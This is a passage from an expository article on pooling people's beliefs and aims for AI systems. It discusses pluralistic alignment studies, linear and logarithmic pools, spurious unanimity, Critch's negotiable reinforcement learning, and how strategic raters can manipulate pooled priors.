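Comparisons also don't record how strongly a minority holds its opinion. If 90% of raters find one text twice as plausible as another, and 10% find the other a million times as plausible, the logarithmic pool gives the minority's text a higher probability, even though most comparisons pick the majority's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always even rank options by their average score across people from comparisons alone, however many there are. The ranking is correct under certain conditions, for instance if people's departures from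 the average are independent and follow the same bell curve for every option. Beliefs that divide people into camps are unlikely to meet that condition.

Their partial remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each option rather than a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% when it trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% when it trained on both. The drop suggests that the method can detect a mixture of standards. Someone building a prior could use it to flag texts that divide raters, but not to determine which raters are right.

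### Training for the spread of opinion

Some developers want a model to reproduce people's disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works on this and related goals in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They use the term "distributional pluralism" for the aim of giving each answer as often as the people in a stated population do. If every person belongs to exactly one group, the population's distribution of answers is a linear pool of the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. Training with log loss on a representative sample automatically pushes the model toward this distribution.

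The linear pool is the right rule here because the model is predicting what people will say. Using the result as a prior for a factual claim also requires assuming that the claim is as likely to be true as a randomly chosen person is to believe it.

A model can also match the whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the correct overall share, 50%. They also describe a group whose members choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the probability, but it gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chooses. The divergence with people's answers first is infinite in this case, so it is a useful training loss when minority views matter.

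Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used that loss to fine-tune existing models, that is, to train them further on new data. Their dataset paired thousands of survey questions with the answers of different groups of Americans. They measured error by how far a model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the human answers. Fine-tuning reduced this distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best prompting methods. On one set of questions, the largest model's distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094, while a fresh sample of people would have scored 0.031. The improvement carried over to a survey by another institution.

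In a smaller experiment from *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on people's political opinions. The average distance on unseen questions was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Making the original model's probabilities less extreme brought the average to only 0.17, so training did more than make the model less confident. Training also had side effects that were hard to predict. For example, the model lost some of its creative ability when Jo trained it on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

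### Whether the spread survives training

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether log loss preserves variety. They trained four small models on individual answers to three large surveys, and measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before training, answers from three of the models matched about 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical match rate for every model and survey was within 10% of the human rate. Training on small datasets could move the match rate further from the human rate, and one model that started close to it became much more repetitive before it recovered.

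They also prove that the gap between the model's matching rate and people's can't exceed the square root of KL(people || model). Training with log loss reduces this divergence, so the result is consistent with the derivation of the linear pool. But matching rates measure only how varied the answers are. An 80–20 split and a 20–80 split both produce matching answers 68% of the time.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing the standard deviation of models' answers with that of people's, using World Values Survey data from 12 countries. The ratio was 1.22 for a 70-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. It fell to 0.59 after the first stage of training to follow instructions, while accuracy improved by less than a percentage point. Further training on the survey produced the most accurate model, but its ratio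 was 0.50 overall and only 0.11 for Nigeria.

The two studies are compatible, because Ziaei's most accurate model used a different loss, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, one to favour and one to avoid. Ziaei also normally took each model's most probable answer, which hides any variety in its probabilities. Sampling answers from those probabilities instead barely helped the models trained on pairs, so the probabilities themselves had lost variety. Ziaei did not repeat that check on the model trained with log loss.

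Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model can raise it by always giving the majority's answer. If people split 60–40, that model is right 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the split is right 52% of the time. Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning with a reward meant to reflect the distribution of answers. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, and the ratio fell to 0.21.

A model that no longer reproduces disagreement may still be able to describe it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 questions about economics to compare three models trained only to predict text with versions trained further as assistants. When the models answered as individual Americans, the text predictors came closer to the real distribution of opinion in every comparison. When asked to state the percentages directly, the assistants generally did better. Claude Opus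 4.6, tested only on stating percentages, did best. Its average distance from the real distribution was 0.267, compared with 0.582 for guessing that all answers were equally common.

When the assistants played members of different groups, they also exaggerated the differences between the groups about twofold, while the text predictors shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size. A developer who wanted a model's estimate of human disagreement would probably do better to ask for percentages than to sample invented people. Asking for percentages would also give the developer the separate figures, and so a choice of how to pool them.

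A developer might instead ask a language model to summarise people's views, with no explicit formula. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. A smaller model trained on people's ratings scored the summaries. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of human judges (about 0.48), so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

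## Acting on a pooled prior when people's aims also differ

An AI system that has pooled people's beliefs still has to decide what to do, and people also disagree about what is worth doing. If the system averages their aims separately from their beliefs and then chooses the action with the highest expected value, it will sometimes reject an action that everybody wants, and whether that is a fault depends on why they want it.

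### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two men who agree to fight a duel. One will win and the other will die. Each man's utilities, which measure how much he values each outcome, are 1 for winning, 0 for calling off the duel and −5 for dying. If he expects to win with probability p, the duel is worth p − 5(1 − p) to him, which is positive when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both men are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight.

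They can't both be right. If each is 85% sure he'll win, the average of their beliefs gives each man an even chance, which makes the duel worth −2 to both. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people favour the same action only because their disagreement about facts cancels out their disagreement about aims. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that society should stop it.

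Voters can agree in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some people support a constitutional amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Everyone therefore favors a two-thirds rule, although at least one side must be wrong about how many voters agree with it.

### Why separate averages can't respect every agreement

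Elkin and Pettigrew give another example. Jasper and Kamal are thinking of seeing a film called *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a casino heist. Jasper thinks it is a documentary with probability 3/4, and Kamal thinks it is a heist with probability 3/4. Jasper's utilities are 3 for a documentary and −5 for a heist, and Kamal's are the reverse. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Each expects the film to be worth 3/4 × 3 − 1/4 × 5 = 1, so both want to go.

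If they average their beliefs, each kind of film has a probability of 1/2. If they also average their utilities, each kind is worth −1 (see the table), so they stay at home. A logarithmic pool would give the same probabilities and therefore the same decision.

| Expected value of going | With Jasper's utilities | With Kamal's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| With Jasper's beliefs | 1 | −3 |
| With Kamal's beliefs | −3 | 1 |

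With two people, multiplying average beliefs by average utilities amounts to averaging over all four ways to pair one set of beliefs with one set of utilities. Two of those pairs combine one person's beliefs with the other's utilities, a combination that neither person holds.

Unequal weights can preserve a unanimous preference in a particular case. With 90% of the weight on Jasper's beliefs and utilities, going is worth 0.28. But the same weights will overrule a unanimous preference in another case. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved that this problem is general. As *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarises their results, a group that maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must have a dictator if its members' beliefs differ. The linear pool avoids this problem only when everyone has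 the same aims.

The group's choice can also depend on how much detail the description of the options includes. If "going to the cinema" counts as a single outcome, it is worth 1 to both people and the group goes. If the description distinguishes documentaries from heist films, the group stays at home. Elkin and Pettigrew report a result by Matthias Hild in which the group's preference keeps reversing as the description becomes more detailed. In theory, the group could include every detail anyone cares about, but no real system could list them all.

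### Which agreements deserve respect

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the requirement to respect every agreement is too strong. They would apply it only when everybody agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. It then doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win. They prove that, under this weaker requirement, the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a linear pool of its members' probabilities. The economist Howard Raiffa had earlier described experts who all prefer one option, although another has higher expected utility when their beliefs and utilities are averaged. He thought the group should choose the option with the higher average-based expected utility.

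However, people can agree on a probability and still have more to learn from each other. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the weaker requirement can conflict with what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information. For example, the two forecasters who see separate clues each say 0.8, although the clues together justify 0.94. Both would refuse to pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, but they would both buy it if they compared clues.

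Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone must prefer the change, and some single belief could justify everyone's preference. They reason that two people can both be right if they trade because their tastes differ, but not if they trade because their beliefs conflict. Jasper wants to go only if the probability of a documentary is above 5/8, and Kamal only if it is below 3/8. No shared belief satisfies both, so their agreement fails the test.

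In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society keeps a set of priors that contains only weighted averages of its members' priors, so it respects their consensus and adds no doubt beyond their disagreement. But *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that spurious unanimity can arise even when people share the same set. Suppose Jasper and Kamal both allow any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 that a film is a documentary rather than a heist, and each judges an option by its worst expected value. Each then values the film at −3, Jasper because the probability of a heist could be as high as 3/4 and Kamal because the probability of a documentary could be. Both would rather do a chore worth −2, although their average utility from the film is −1 whichever kind it is. The 2025 paper proposes respecting agreement only where people's tastes coincide.

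### Paying people in influence for good predictions

A system could instead keep each person's beliefs and aims together. It would score each action for Jasper using Jasper's own beliefs and aims, do the same for Kamal, and add the scores. Only the two cells worth 1 would then count, so Jasper and Kamal would go to the cinema. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how such a system must behave if it keeps making observations and decisions.

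In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

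A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities can't follow that policy. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that under every fixed-weight policy, at least one person expects to do worse than under the bet.

Their general result concerns Pareto-optimal policies, which nobody can improve for one person without making them worse for another. After observations o, such a policy must choose the action with the highest value of

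w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂)

Here wᵢ is person i's starting weight, Pᵢ(o) is the probability person i gave to the observations, and Eᵢ(Uᵢ) is the utility person i would now expect from the action. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, splitting would score 14 and the robot would always split. The weights would still shift, but not enough to change the decision.

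The proof is short. The robot can choose at random between policies at the outset, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex region. Every point on the outer edge of that region maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. A single decision maker would maximise the same sum if a weighted coin toss had decided whether Alice or Bob was right about both how the world works and what to aim for. This decision maker uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about how the toss landed, so the weights change just as they do in Raiffa's formula for the linear pool, except that they now apply to aims as well as beliefs. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to an older theorem by John Harsanyi that recommends a fixed weighted sum of utilities. The conference version of the result is Desai, Critch and Russell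 (2018), *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

### Whether that is fair

B found the report about the diners much less surprising than A did, so their weights moved from equal to about 0.20 for A and 0.80 for B. Under Critch's rule, B would also have 80% of the say over what the system tries to achieve. After the 1,000 settled questions on which B led A by one percentage point, B's aims would count about 290,000 times as much as A's. If A wanted more parks and B wanted more car parks, B's small lead in forecasting would have no bearing on which of them deserves to get their way.

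Critch doesn't recommend the rule as it stands. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said it could lead to many bad outcomes, because people agree to a plan that looks good by their own beliefs and then lose influence at every step if those beliefs are wrong. Filan compared this with the stock market, which also rewards people who know more and which most people seem to tolerate. Critch replied that people have revolted against that too, citing Occupy Wall Street.

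The case for the rule is that it makes people more willing to share a system. Critch was thinking of two countries that must either agree on a joint AI system or race to build their own. If the joint system offers each country less than it could, one of them may walk away. Critch and Russell add that the arrangement works only if the parties still uphold it after their implicit bets have been settled, which seems doubtful for a country that has just lost most of its influence. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, and even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal.

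The cake bet fails the no-betting test. Alice prefers the bet to an even split only if she thinks red is more than 2/3 likely, and Bob only if he thinks it is less than 1/3 likely. If they pooled their beliefs and arrived at 1/2, each would expect only 15 from the bet and would rather have half the cake. Critch sees the bet as a gain that the two would be foolish to pass up, while Gilboa and colleagues see it as a sign that at least one of them is mistaken.

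A designer can avoid the worst of this by treating beliefs and aims differently. Evidence can shift the weights on people's beliefs, as it does in a labelled mixture, while the weights on their aims stay fixed. Alice and Bob would then split the cake, each giving up 7 in expected utility to be sure of getting some. This suits a public system better than a treaty between rivals, because members of the public mostly can't opt out. Critch prefers to have people share information before they agree on anything, so that fewer of them start with mistaken beliefs. The theorem assumes that they have already done this and still disagree, even though each knows what the others believe.

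### Who gains by joining a pool

People might also refuse to contribute to a pool that they expect to make them worse off. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when pooling benefits every member. They treat the competing tendencies inside a neural network as agents and represent each one as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the agent wants and what it expects. An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes that occur. It gains from joining if that average is higher when outcomes follow the pool than when they follow its own distribution.

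With two possible outcomes, some agent always loses unless all the agents agree. An agent gains when the pooled probability of the outcome it favours is higher than its own. Suppose one agent gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.8. Any average lies in between, so the first agent gains and the second loses. If two agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

The linear pool fails however many outcomes there are. For two agents with equal weights, their gains add up to

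−½ × Σ [P₁(o) − P₂(o)] × [ln P₁(o) − ln P₂(o)]

The two brackets always have the same sign, so the total is negative whenever the agents differ, and at least one of them must lose.

With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit everyone. Suppose two agents both give the first outcome 0.80. One gives the second and third outcomes 0.19 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.19. Because each agent gives the other's second choice so little probability, the logarithmic pool raises their shared favourite to 0.902 and gives the remaining outcomes 0.049 each. Both agents' welfare rises from −0.540 to −0.509, whereas under the linear pool it would fall to −0.805. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no weights let every member gain. With equal weights, the welfare of A and B, who have opposite favourites, falls from −0.61 to −1.69.

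This is a reason to use the logarithmic pool to combine goals, but hardly a reason to use it to combine beliefs about facts. The measure gives a pool a higher score for assigning more probability to an agent's favourite outcome than the agent does. Someone who thinks an infection is probably airborne doesn't want it to be airborne, and has no reason to prefer a pool that makes this more probable than the evidence supports. A and B both preferred the linear pool when they judged the pools by the accuracy they expected.

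Elkin and Pettigrew consider a stricter condition called no regrets, under which the group never makes a bet that any member expects to lose money on. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the infection is airborne. The linear pool of A's and B's priors values it at $42.50. If the group buys at that price, A expects to lose $37.50, and if it sells, B expects to lose the same amount. Any single pooled probability causes this problem whenever people disagree. A set of priors avoids it, because the group can buy for $5 or less, sell for $80 or more, and refuse to trade in between.

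To motivate the condition, Elkin and Pettigrew describe Lisa and Stan, who are buying a used car together. Lisa would pay $6,000 and Stan $9,999. They compromise on $8,000 and then learn from an appraiser that the car is worth at most $6,000. Lisa, the pessimist, is right in this example, but if the car had been worth $10,000, a group that met the condition would have missed a bargain because of her. If an AI system had thousands of raters and never did anything that any one of them expected to lose by, it would do very little.

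### What exaggeration can achieve

Everything so far assumes that people report what they believe, but someone who cares about what the system does has a reason to misreport. Suppose B wants the hospital to spend money on ventilation and so overstates their confidence in air, while A answers honestly. In the two dishonest reports below, B divides the remaining probability equally between surfaces and droplets, and the multiplicative pool assumes a uniform shared prior.

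| What B reports for air | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.390 |
| 0.998 | 0.524 | 0.846 | 0.981 |
| 0.999998 | 0.525 | 0.994 | 0.99998 |

B can never push the linear pool above 0.525, because half the weight is on A's report, which B can't change. The other two pools have no such limit because they multiply probabilities, so B can outweigh A by reporting that the alternatives are extremely unlikely.

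A may well exaggerate in response. If A reports 0.998 for surfaces and B reports 0.998 for air, the two routes again get equal probability, but droplets fall to 0.001 in the linear pool and 0.016 in the logarithmic pool, even though both people's honest probability for droplets is 0.15. The hospital would then not buy the $12,000 screens, which save $100,000 if droplets are the main route, although A and B both think they are worth buying.

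In a large group, the linear pool is more vulnerable to people who try to promote a hypothesis, while the logarithmic pool is more vulnerable to people who try to suppress one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters give two ordinary hypotheses about 0.5 each and a strange one about one in a million. The other 100 misreport their beliefs together to shift the result, and the system accepts no probability below one in a million. If these 100 claim to be nearly certain of the strange hypothesis, its pooled probability is 0.1 in the linear pool and only 15 in a million in the logarithmic pool. If they instead give one ordinary hypothesis one in a million and the other nearly everything, the first falls from about 0.5 to 0.45 in the linear pool and to 0.20 in the logarithmic pool.

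A median is harder to manipulate than an average, because someone whose honest answer is above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher number. But separate medians for rival hypotheses may not sum to one, and rescaling them so that they do gives people a new reason to misreport. A small minority that is better informed also has little effect on a median.

### What proper scoring rules can prevent

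If the system pays raters by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports, and they care about nothing else, they have no reason to exaggerate. They usually do care about something else. Suppose the system charges B k dollars times the squared error of B's probability for air, B has a share w of the weight in a linear pool, and raising the pooled probability from 0 to 1 would be worth g dollars to B. Overstating the probability by d then costs B k × d² on average and gains w × g × d. The best choice for B is

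d = w × g ÷ (2k)

If k is $100, g is $80 and B has half the weight, B overstates by 0.2 and claims to be certain. With one hundredth of the weight, B overstates by only 0.004. Higher payments and larger groups both reduce exaggeration without removing it, unless the group is organised like the campaigners, who also gain from each other's reports.

The choice of score also matters. When B's report for air goes from 0.998 to 0.999998, the average extra penalty rises only from 0.064 to 0.065 under the quadratic score, summed over the three routes, but from 0.77 to 2.15 under the logarithmic score. A designer who uses a logarithmic pool should therefore probably score people logarithmically too, because that score more heavily penalizes the false near-zeros that do the most damage.

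Critch's shifting weights act as a score that sets each person's influence, so people who misstate their beliefs lose influence when their stated predictions fail. But Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve. People could overstate how well they would do without the shared system to bargain for a larger starting weight. They could also misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the system's decisions affect them.

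A scoring rule works only if there is an outcome to score. A designer could mix checkable questions with uncheckable ones and hope that raters who can't tell them apart will answer both honestly. This may work for forecasts a few months ahead. It is less likely to work for the hypotheses where a learned human prior depends most on people's judgment, because raters can usually see that nobody will ever find out the answer.
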